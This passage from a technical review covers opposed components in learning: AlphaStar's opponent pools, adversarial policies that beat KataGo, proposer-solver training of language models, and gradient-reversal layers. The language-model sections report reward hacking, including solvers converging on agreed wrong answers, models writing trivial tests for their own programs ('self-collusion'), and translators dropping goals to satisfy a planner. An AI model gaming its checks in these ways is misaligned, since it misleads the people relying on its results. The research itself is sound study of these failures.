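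*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a more elaborate pool built for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game with many counter-strategies. DeepMind (2019) illustrates forgetting by comparing three of the game's units, the Void Ray, Stalker and Immortal, to rock, paper and scissors.

Playing every past version equally often wastes games on opponents that the agent always beats. AlphaStar's method instead chose an opponent with a probability proportional to

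(1 − x)^k

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and k is a positive number. With k = 1 and three opponents that the agent beats 100, 70 and 20 per cent of the time, it would play them in 0, 27 and 73 per cent of games.

Twelve agents trained at the same time for 44 days, and frozen copies of them brought the pool to almost 900 players. The three main agents played 35 per cent of their games against current agents and 50 per cent against past players, with harder opponents chosen more often. The other 15 per cent were mostly against past players they could no longer beat and old exploiters. Exploiters are agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole pool, and they don't have to play well against anyone else. The final main agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players.

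In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. Pure self-play scored 46 per cent on this measure, while the three methods that used past versions scored 69 to 71 per cent. Elo ratings alone would not have revealed this forgetting, because pure self-play was rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an equal mix of self-play and difficult past opponents. Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693 with one type of exploiter and to 1,824 with both.

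AlphaStar's human opponents did not know whom they were playing, so these games do not show whether a person could have found a weakness by playing it repeatedly. In a fighting game described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained against pools of opponents were harder to exploit than an agent trained without an adaptive opponent, but a newly trained exploiter still beat each of them more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

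Pools of opponents are still in use. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew 75 per cent of opponents from past versions of the learner and the rest from 20 fixed policies, some of which had learned to race alone. But past versions don't always help. In the card game Big 2, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that an agent trained against the current version of itself won 43.5 per cent of games against the strongest scripted opponent, compared with 40.6 per cent for one trained against past versions. Training was short, and the paper suggests that the variety of past opponents might help in longer runs.

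Whether self-play leads to cycling in a particular game may matter more. *GARIP* (2026) describes a method that keeps a learner close to a running average of its past policies. The method helped in games where plain self-play cycled. In a board game where plain self-play did not cycle, it produced the player that was hardest to exploit, and an opponent trained to beat that player won only 25 per cent of games.

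The effect of self-play also depended on the game in *PillagerBench* (2025), where a language-model agent in Minecraft played against an identical copy of itself in two team contests. In the contest where the opponent's strategy mattered little, the agent's average margin against other opponents improved from −8 to −1.8 points. In the other contest, the margin fell from +3 to −5.2 because the agent had specialized in playing against itself.

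### A weak player that beats a superhuman Go program

A pool of past opponents protects an agent against players it has already met, but self-play can still leave weaknesses that no opponent has tested. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) gave a reason for optimism about very strong players in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They proposed that many games are shaped like a spinning top, with a wide middle, where players of similar skill form many cycles, and a narrow tip, where the best players form few. *JiangJun* (2023) found a wide middle of this kind in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess.

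In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play. They kept KataGo fixed and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

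The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. This adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a fixed rule and trained another adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until one move before the capture.

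This adversary won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. The three therefore form a cycle in which KataGo, near the tip of the spinning top, loses to a player far below it.

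The self-play score could not have revealed this. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, KataGo averages 0 against itself, however serious its weaknesses. The adversary averages 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95, against it. The duality gap, the sum of what each side could gain by switching to a best response, is therefore at least 1.89 out of a possible 2.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a head start to beat KataGo in a match in July 2026. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin received two stones, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin won the match 2–1 (강성전, 2026, *'알파고 충격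 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Ke Jie, a former opponent of AlphaGo, said in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play stupidly (凤凰网, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*). He made the remark on a livestream and it was not a test, but it fits the earlier results.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that an opponent in a game must improve to stay challenging, unlike in training where language models set each other problems. The Go adversary is an exception, since it became very good at beating KataGo without becoming good at Go.

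### Why self-play missed the weakness, and how far defences worked

In self-play, KataGo and its copy misjudge rings of stones in the same way, so neither tends to steer the game towards one, and positions that would correct the mistake are rare in training. This explanation gained support when KataGo's developers began 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions based on the attack. The original adversary then won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move, using a variation of the same attack.

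Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training on such positions, which had continued and expanded. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods and then combines the results, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this local processing might explain the trouble with large rings.

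| Defended program | Attack | Positions per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
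| KataGo after nine rounds | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a player that only meets its equal may never explore the positions that expose its errors. They also leave open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more generally. Training a strong Go program without self-play would help to separate the two explanations, but they did not do this.

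The nine rounds also show how an untested weakness differs from forgetting. Each new version of KataGo could generally still beat all the earlier adversaries if it searched at least 16 positions per move, so it had not forgotten its old defences. It lost to new variations on the ring that a human would have found no harder to handle. Keeping a pool of old adversaries would not have been enough, because the pool would not have included the next successful attack.

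The defences made attacks harder. One adversary's win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent when KataGo searched eight times as many positions, and defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually fix the weakness. They also suggest methods that build a population of strategies, though they did not test these on Go.

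## Language models that play two roles with one set of weights

Playing a board game produces new positions and a winner, but a language model learning mathematics or programming needs a supply of problems, and people are slow to write good ones. Some researchers therefore train a proposer that writes problems together with a solver that attempts them. Often one network plays both roles, with a different prompt for each, and training adjusts the same weights to improve both. A program such as a Python interpreter or a proof checker usually checks the answers.

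### When the two rewards are opposed

Let s be the share of attempts at a problem that the solver gets right. In the simplest scheme,

solver's average reward = s
proposer's reward = 1 − s

The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant. The proposer does best by writing unsolvable problems, but the solver learns nothing from them because every attempt earns the same reward, zero.

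*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common correction, rewarding the proposer only for problems that the solver gets right some but not all of the time. R-Zero, the system that Dineen and colleagues build on, has no outside checker, so s is the share of the solver's answers to a problem that match its most common answer. The proposer's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s if s lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and zero otherwise.

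| s | 1 − s | 1 − s, partly solved problems only | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either correction, the roles are only partly opposed. Both gain when a problem the solver could not solve becomes barely solvable, or, in R-Zero, when s rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Beyond that point, the proposer's reward falls as the solver's rises.

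### Seven versions of one experiment

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained a model with 4 billion weights in both roles. The proposer wrote a short Python function and an input, and the solver had to predict the printed output. They varied three things:

- The filter. When it was on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. When it was off, any readable response got in.
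- The solver's reward. A truth reward paid 1 for matching the program's real output. An agreement reward ignored the real output and paid each answer the share of the 16 answers to that problem, itself included, that were identical to it.
- The proposer's answer key. The proposer always earned 1 − s, measured on eight fresh attempts, but s came either from the real output or from the output that the proposer itself had claimed.

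A repeat of the experiment used a tiny artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. The model had not encountered this language before, and every valid expression in it has exactly one value. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on the coding task and 0.53 on the artificial-language task.

| Filter | Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Coding | Artificial language |
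|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Truth | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the coding task, the filter determined whether solvers learned to predict outputs. Solvers trained with it learned to do so even if they never received a truth reward, while all four runs without it ended far below where they had started.

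Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without the filter, but this holds only for the coding task. In the artificial language, the two solvers with a truth reward stayed near their starting level, because the interpreter cannot produce an ambiguous output and so serves the same purpose as the filter. The artificial-language test had only 150 expressions, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The rises to about 0.60 are therefore weak evidence of learning, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are far too large to be noise.

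The truth-rewarded solvers failed on Python because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on an internal setting that Python randomizes at each run. No answer to such a program is reliably right. This failure does fit the opposition between the roles, because an unpredictable program keeps s low and so earns the proposer a high reward for as long as the solver keeps trying, much as a noisy television keeps rewarding a curious agent.

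### Why agreement displaced correctness

The agreement reward can also fail by reinforcing a wrong answer. Suppose that 9 of the 16 answers to a problem are the same wrong number, 4 are correct, and the other 3 all differ. Each copy of the wrong number earns 9/16, or 0.56, each correct answer earns 0.25, and the average over the group is 0.39. The training method, GRPO, makes answers that score above this average more likely, so the wrong number becomes more common and the correct answer rarer. Once all 16 answers are the same, they all earn 1, and training has no signal left to correct the mistake.

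In the two unfiltered coding runs with this reward, the gap between agreement and accuracy reached about 1.0, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps, because the solver's answers all agreed with each other but were almost always wrong.

The filter does not prevent this, since 16 identical wrong answers to a clean program would also earn full reward. It probably didn't happen in training because the most common answer to a clean program is more often right, so rewarding agreement mostly favours the same changes as rewarding correctness. The runs lasted at most 700 steps, and a longer one might still have collapsed.

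During the collapse, the two roles are no longer in conflict if the proposer's reward uses the real output as the answer key. A solver that is always wrong then gives the proposer a reward of 1 − 0 = 1, and the solver also gets 1 for agreeing with itself. The two rewards add up to 2, whereas they would add up to 1 if the solver's answers were marked correctly. Neither role can get more than 1, so the collapsed state is a Nash equilibrium, and a measure like the duality gap would be zero. Both roles benefit from the same faulty reward, which is closer to collusion, although nothing in the training requires either role to represent the other or to plan anything.

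Giving the proposer access to the truth did not help. On the coding task, the agreement-rewarded solver collapsed in fewer steps than it did with a proposer that used its own claims. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the truth-checked proposer's cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs. In the artificial language, the run with the truth-checked proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. The faster collapse may be real, but the evidence for it is thin and the explanation is still a guess.

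### Loosening the filter

Pu and colleagues also let through a fraction of the failed programs, using the agreement reward and a proposer that checked its own claims. When they let through 5 per cent, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the coding test barely changed (0.674 to 0.668). Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 per cent, but only 0.004 at 40 per cent.

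Even that collapse did not initially lower the average score on a broader mixture of tests. The average was 0.329 at 40 per cent, slightly above its starting level, and fell below that level only at 70 per cent, long after the model had lost the skill under training.

Strict filtering for 150 steps, followed by 5 per cent leakage, did not protect the model. By step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the filter was left unchanged. Oddly, accuracy was also much lower than with 5 per cent leakage from the start, so results may vary considerably between runs.

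Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of proposals entered the pool, and learning stalled. The shortage arose because problems had to be neither too easy nor too hard, and the proposer could no longer meet that requirement. The strict filter had seemed to be the cause, but letting in more failed programs did not enlarge the pool until training had already collapsed.

### Problems that satisfy the reward and teach little

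A filter can guarantee that a problem has an answer but not that it is worth solving, and proposers earn their reward with bad problems in several ways.

Dineen and colleagues found that R-Zero's proposer, a separate copy of the same starting model as the solver, settled on a few templates that reliably drew inconsistent answers from the solver. Nearly all of the loss of variety came between the first and second of five rounds. Standard measures of word overlap did not detect it because the wording still varied. Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15 or 25 per cent of tokens from the proposer's output, except those it needs for formatting. The blocked set changes with each batch, which keeps the proposer from relying on any fixed phrasing for long.

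When 25 per cent of the vocabulary was blocked during problem writing, a solver with 8 billion weights averaged 43.8 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.4 after ordinary R-Zero training and 38.9 for the untrained model. At 4 billion weights, blocking 15 per cent raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25 per cent lowered it to 36.5. The smaller model may lack the capacity to write good problems without a quarter of its vocabulary.

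*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different drift in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. The proposer, again a separate network, wrote easier variants of theorems that the solver had not yet proved. When its only reward was 1 − s on solvable problems, it began writing long, convoluted ones. More than 80 per cent of their conclusions were alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10 per cent in the target theorems. The solver had more problems to practise on but proved fewer of the targets. Adding a frozen copy of the model as a guide, which gave irrelevant or messy problems lower scores, kept the proposer's output close to the style of the targets. The estimated long-run share of targets solved rose only modestly, from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent, and such estimates can shift by about 1 point when the researchers drop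 half of the data.

*CompassPlay* tests rewarding the proposer for helping the solver instead of for the solver's failures. The reward is the cosine between the gradient the solver would get from the proposed problem and the gradient it gets from a reference problem that researchers want it to master. On coding, with the reference problems hidden from the proposer, this beat the usual difficulty reward by 1.5 points, and on mathematics by 2.7 points. In Lean, however, the proposer's prompt contained the reference theorem, and the surest way to match a theorem's gradient is to copy the theorem. By round 75, 96 per cent of the eligible proposals were near-copies, whereas under the difficulty reward the figure had dropped below 1 per cent by round 40. In this case, the reward for helping the solver was easier to exploit than the one that set the proposer against it, though multiplying the helping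 reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

### A solver too predictable to learn from

A change in the solver can also lower the proposer's reward without helping the solver. Suppose a solver has an even chance of proving a theorem on each of eight independent attempts. The chance that all eight succeed or all eight fail is then less than 1 per cent. If the solver instead writes the same proof every time, the attempts always all succeed or all fail, and the proposer receives no reward in either case.

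Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, a method similar to GRPO. The solver's outputs quickly lost their randomness, the share of attempts that succeeded on each theorem clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The final result was essentially the same as without a proposer. When they used a simpler method that trained the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proved at most half the time, its outputs stayed varied and the proposer continued to improve.

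This resembles disengagement in games, but no side has won. The solver's own training removed the variation that both roles needed.

### Proofs in place of tests

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) tried to make the marking impossible to cheat. The proposer writes a specification, which states mathematically what inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in the language Rust and a proof that it is correct. A tool called Verus accepts the program only if it meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests check only a few.

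When Wilf and colleagues skipped the check and trained on every answer, first-attempt success fell from 65.6 to 31.8 per cent on one benchmark, from 25.3 to 11.3 on a second and from 16.2 to 7.8 on a third. Two other changes had smaller effects. Using a fixed set of example problems in the proposer's prompt led to an average relative drop of 10.6 per cent, and removing the examples' difficulty labels led to a drop of 5.6 per cent.

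Verification shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is useful. For example, if a specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. This experiment also doesn't show how training would affect the proposer, because the proposer's weights stayed fixed and it adapted only through the examples in its prompt. The Lean experiments did train the proposer, and it drifted towards convoluted theorems even though a computer checked every proof.

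### Models that write both the program and its tests

Collusion is easiest to see where one model writes both programs and the tests that judge them. If a test is rewarded when programs pass it, an empty test earns both roles full reward. Two papers address this problem with evidence that neither role can alter. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that even rewarding tests that correct programs pass encourages trivial ones. It uses known-good tests to determine which programs are correct and how well the new tests distinguish them from incorrect ones. Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, calls the failure permissiveness collapse and rewards a test according to how much its verdicts reveal about true correctness, but only if better programs are more likely to pass it.

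A penalty for weak tests may not stop a model from writing them when the same weights receive the rewards for both the tests and the programs. *Code-A1* (2026) describes "self-collusion", in which a model that can see its own program writes an easy test for it. If the model loses 0.3 for the weak test and gains 1 for the passing program, its net reward is 0.7.

*V1* (2026) warns of a problem when one model both writes solutions and scores them, and the scoring role earns more reward the closer its scores are to the truth. If training includes pairs of wrong solutions, the model may start writing empty ones, which are very easy to mark as wrong. The writing role earns no reward for these, so the two roles are not colluding. The scoring role gains while the writing role loses, and the whole system gets worse. This is the closest thing to a selfish part in proposer-solver training, though engineers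 chose explicit rewards for both roles.

The strength of such effects depends on how training assigns credit. Most methods use each role's reward to adjust only that role's outputs, so the writer would not be directly rewarded for answers that are easy to score. It would learn to produce them only if training the scorer happened to change the shared weights in that way, or if the two rewards were added together.

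### Whether shared weights restrain exploitation

In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that sharing weights makes exploitation harder. Their model translates a planning task from English into a formal language, and a conventional planning program then looks for a plan. The model has three roles, which share about 95 per cent of its weights. The Actor writes the translation, the Judge predicts whether the planner will succeed, and the Editor repairs translations that fail.

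The planner sees only the translation, so the Actor can exploit it by leaving out a goal and making the task easier. The theorem concerns how much a small change of weights could raise the Actor's reward without a matching rise in real correctness. Let

g = slope of the Actor's reward − a × slope of correctness

where a is a positive constant. The most damaging step of length 1 points along g, and its gain equals the length of g. If g has P independent random entries of typical size σ, that length is about σ√P. A separate Actor can move all P of its weights without affecting the other roles. With shared weights, the theorem counts only changes that leave the Judge and the Editor undisturbed. If these are confined to the Actor's h private weights, the gain is at most σ√h.

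Even taken at face value, the protection is limited. Each role has about 1.67 per cent of the weights to itself, so the possible gain shrinks by a factor of about 7.7 (the square root of 1/0.0167) but does not fall to zero.

The assumptions are harder to accept. One is that g is equally likely to point in any direction, although an exploit such as dropping a goal is a specific behaviour, not a random one. Another is that the gradients of the Judge and the Editor together cover every direction in the shared weights. If each of the roughly 12,000 planner calls in the main run supplied a gradient in one new direction, training would have covered 12,000 directions out of more than 6 billion. This does not refute the assumption, which is about all the gradients that could arise, but training can respond only to the gradients it computes. Zhang and colleagues also give a bound of order σ√(h + k)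 for the case where k directions are uncovered. If k is close to the total number of directions, sharing weights gives almost no protection.

The theorem also excludes collusion, because it counts only exploits that do not affect the Judge or the Editor. Dropping a goal, for example, is an exploit that suits all three roles. The planner succeeds, so the Actor earns 1 plus up to 0.3 from the Judge's score. The Judge can predict the success perfectly, and the Editor has nothing to repair. Since no role loses anything, no role's training discourages the exploit.

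In the experiments, the full system exploited the planner less than a system trained only on the planner's success. The planner solved 70.8 per cent of the full system's translations, and 6.4 per cent of those solved had changed the task. For the other system, the figures were 39.8 and 35.7 per cent. Most of the benefit depended on the Judge, since without it 33.3 per cent of solved translations had changed the task. The Judge gave faithful translations an average score of 0.76 and gave unfaithful ones that the planner had solved 0.48. Yet its training target was the planner's success, which is 1 in both cases. A Judge that met this target exactly would give both the same score, so the useful difference comes from its errors and could shrink with more training.

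The direct comparison with separate networks provides little evidence about exploitation. On the hardest-to-recognize version of a block-stacking task, the shared model scored 71 per cent and three separate models scored 0. A system that had learned to fool the planner would have a high rate of planner success and low faithfulness, but a success rate of 0 means that the separate models never learned to write workable translations. Shared weights alone did not prevent a score of 0 either, since the Actor by itself and the Actor with the Editor both scored 0.

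Sharing weights can carry skills from one role to the other. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one network to write and solve business-style optimization problems. The proposer is rewarded for problems that are valid, come with working code and have a rich structure, not for defeating the solver. Training only the solver also made the proposer's solutions to its own problems more accurate. Training both roles gave an average score of 81.6 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 75.1 per cent for training the solver alone. In R-Zero, where the roles have separate weights, training the proposer did not make it better at solving problems.

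Sharing weights can also let the two roles learn a shared exploit, so *Code-A1* trains separate networks to write programs and tests. These outperformed a single model playing both roles, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the weights. The separate tester could read the program it was testing, while the researchers had to hide it from the single model to prevent collusion. A fair test would give both designs the same information and rewards, then measure how often each scores well on incorrect work.

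## Networks built so that some of their units raise the loss

A proposer and a solver have separate rewards even when they share weights. Researchers can also create a conflict inside a network that has a single loss, by updating some of its weights to increase the loss and the rest to decrease it. They choose which updates to reverse, so they know where the conflict is and how large it is.

Connections between neurons in the brain follow many different learning rules, and the same local signals can strengthen one connection and weaken another. In *Curl Descent*, Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) built networks in which some units raise the loss, to find out whether a network can still learn if some of its connections change in the wrong direction.

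### Two weights, one of them flipped

Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is s times the input, where s is positive. Any pair of weights with w₁w₂ = s is a solution. If the squared input averages 1, the loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)², and gradient descent moves the weights at the speeds

speed of w₁ = w₂(s − w₁w₂)
speed of w₂ = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

Ninou and colleagues flip the sign of the second equation:

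speed of w₂ = −w₁(s − w₁w₂)

Now w₁ lowers the loss and w₂ raises it, so training is a zero-sum game between the two weights. It can still stop only at a solution or at the origin, because reversing w₂'s direction has no effect where its speed is zero. But the reversal does change which of these points are stable.

At a solution, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are 0, for movement along the curve of solutions, and w₁² − w₂². The second is negative only if |w₂| > |w₁|, so half of the solutions lose their stability. With s = 1, the solution (0.5, 2) is still stable and (2, 0.5) is not. Near a solution, w₁ shrinks an error at a rate of w₂² while w₂ enlarges it at a rate of w₁², so the error shrinks overall only if the first rate is larger.

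Under ordinary gradient descent, the origin is a saddle with eigenvalues s and −s. After the flip, the eigenvalues are imaginary, si and −si, so weights near the origin circle it.

The flipped equations also keep w₁² + w₂² constant, so the weights always move along a circle. The circle passes through a solution only if w₁² + w₂² is at least 2s. (The paper prints s, but its equations give 2s.) With s = 1, weights that start at (0.5, 0.5) go around the circle forever, and the loss oscillates between 0.28 and 0.78. Ordinary descent from the same point reaches the solution (1, 1).

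From (2, −2), ordinary descent goes straight to the saddle and stays there, with a loss of 0.5, while the flipped network moves around its circle to a solution near (−0.36, −2.81). From nearby starting points, ordinary descent escapes the saddle, but slowly, so the flipped network can reach a solution sooner, even if its loss rises at first.

### How much flipping a larger network tolerates

Ninou and colleagues next studied networks with M inputs, N hidden units and one output, which learned to imitate a fixed random network of the same design. They flipped either some of the readout weights (those from the hidden units to the output) or all the weights from certain inputs to the hidden layer.

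A mixture of flipped and ordinary weights does not descend any single loss. Suppose a network has two hidden units with activities h₁ and h₂, the second unit's readout weight is flipped, and the output error is e. The updates to the two readout weights are then −eh₁ and +eh₂. Raising the second weight changes the first update at the rate −h₁h₂, and raising the first weight changes the second update at the rate +h₁h₂. With a single loss, these rates would be equal. Flipping every weight produces no conflict, because the whole network then climbs the loss.

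The limit on readout flips is easiest to see with one input. The solutions are then stable if

(sum of squared readout weights) + (sum of squared input weights of unflipped units) > (sum of squared input weights of flipped units)

For random weights of the usual size, the first sum is about 1, while the other two grow with the number of units, so about half of the units in a wide network can be flipped. Ninou and colleagues analyzed large networks and found the same upper limit of one half. They also showed that networks with more hidden units than inputs tolerate flips better.

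When the flips are in the weights from the inputs, their number matters much less than the ratio of inputs (M) to hidden units (N). The solutions become unstable once M/N exceeds roughly 0.3, so stability requires at least about three times as many hidden units as inputs. The flipped weights enlarge an error at a rate of about 1, and the readout weights shrink it at an average rate of N/M. An N/M slightly above one is not enough because the correction is much weaker than average for some combinations of inputs.

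In these networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers, the eigenvalues at a solution are always real, whichever weights are flipped. But at the origin, each flipped readout weight turns a pair of real eigenvalues into an imaginary pair. If the weights start small, the conflict therefore causes rotation early in training. It causes none close to a solution, although the Jacobian there still has an antisymmetric part.

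### Chaos in one layer, faster learning in the other

Ninou and colleagues simulated networks of 220 neurons, counting inputs and hidden units, to see what happens beyond the stability limits. They trained each network for 100,000 passes over 250 examples and rescaled the weights after every pass to keep the calculation stable.

When too many of the input weights were flipped, learning became chaotic. The weights fluctuated irregularly without settling, and the network performed badly. Flipping readout weights had a quite different effect. In one test, Ninou and colleagues flipped 60 per cent of them and started the network 10⁻¹⁵ away from a solution that was unstable according to their theory. The loss rose sharply, then fell again as the weights found another region with low error. They suspect that this recovery depends on the network having only one output.

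Flips sometimes made learning faster than ordinary gradient descent. In a nonlinear network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, flipping one of the 1,010 weights, in the readout layer, was enough. The advantage was clear with 500 or more training examples. It shrank as more readout weights were flipped, but was still present when half of them were. It also appeared without the rescaling, and with another common type of unit (ReLU), though it was smaller with ReLU. When the network being imitated was complicated enough, both methods did equally badly.

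A network can therefore contain parts that push its loss up and still learn well, so good performance is weak evidence that a network has no internal conflict. The networks tested were small, with random inputs and a single output, and nobody has shown that the speed-up carries over to large models. Ninou and colleagues call the flipped neurons "adversarial". The experimenters fixed the flips in advance and nothing in training could make them spread, so the neurons are not selfish in the way a meiotic driver is.

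### Features trained to defeat one of their own outputs

Engineers have reversed gradients for practical reasons since Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the gradient reversal layer in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Suppose a company has labelled studio photographs of its products and wants to recognize the same products in customers' unlabelled snapshots. A classifier trained on the studio photographs may rely on features, such as even lighting, that the snapshots lack.

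The remedy is to attach two output heads to the same feature layers. One head names the product, and the other guesses whether the image is a studio photograph or a snapshot. Both heads learn normally. But between the features and the second head sits a layer that passes activity forwards unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back. The feature layers therefore learn to help the first head and to defeat the second:

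update of shared weights = −η × (slope of product loss − λ × slope of source loss)

Suppose that, with respect to one shared weight, the product loss has a slope of −0.2 and the source loss has a slope of 0.5, with λ = 1. The weight rises by 0.7η, which lowers the product loss by 0.14η and raises the source loss by 0.35η. In ordinary multi-task training, the same weight would fall by 0.3η, which would lower the source loss by 0.15η and raise the product loss by 0.06η.

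A longer account, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), defines the layer by two "incompatible" equations, which set its output equal to its input but its derivative to −1 instead of 1. No function has both properties. The layer lets standard software train the opposed parts in a single backward pass.

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analyse the result as a game with three players: the feature layers and the two heads. They show that it matters how one divides the weights among players. In their example, the first two players lower, and the third raises,

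J = ½(w₁² + 4w₁w₂ + w₂² − w₃²)

The game has a Nash equilibrium where all three weights are 0. But if one player controls both w₁ and w₂, that player can lower J from 0 to −1 by moving them to −1 and 1, and the game no longer has an equilibrium. In an ordinary network, where nobody has specified the players, a researcher would have to guess which weights to group as one player before checking whether any group could gain.

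Gradient reversal can also cause the rotation seen in GANs. Another of Acuna and colleagues' examples has the eigenvalues −2 and −3 ± 99i. Infinitely small steps would converge, but by the rule that Mescheder and colleagues used for GANs, real steps must be smaller than about 0.0006. (Acuna and colleagues print a limit ten times as high, which does not follow from their formula.)

To fix this, they average the update at the current weights with the update at a trial point one step ahead. On a test of transfer from computer-generated images to real photographs, this raised the original method's accuracy from 71.7 to 73.8 per cent and a newer method's from 72.9 to 76.4 per cent. The newer method also needed only about a third as many steps, although each step takes two gradient calculations. Extragradient, which damps rotation in simple games, did worse than plain gradient descent in their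 experiments on handwritten digits because it needed very small steps.

### Gradient reversal in current systems

Researchers still use the layer widely, and *Bi-level Heterogeneous Learning for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) calls it a standard technique. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses it to discourage a network's features from encoding gender. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) uses it to help a model for adult brain scans work on newborns. There, λ follows a common schedule,

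λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. The opposition is absent at the start, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and is almost at full strength by halfway.

The opposition doesn't always help. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, tested the original method on recognizing emotions in speech. Compared with no adaptation, it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 points between English datasets and 8.2 points between languages. They then removed the separate source head and gave its job to the emotion classifier, which was trained to make its predictions on the two datasets differ while the feature extractor was trained to make them alike. This version raised accuracy over no adaptation by an average of 7.3 points between English datasets and 5.0 points between languages. It still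 has a reversed gradient, so the improvement did not come from removing the conflict. The classifier and the feature extractor are now trained toward the same goal on one term of the loss and opposite goals on another.

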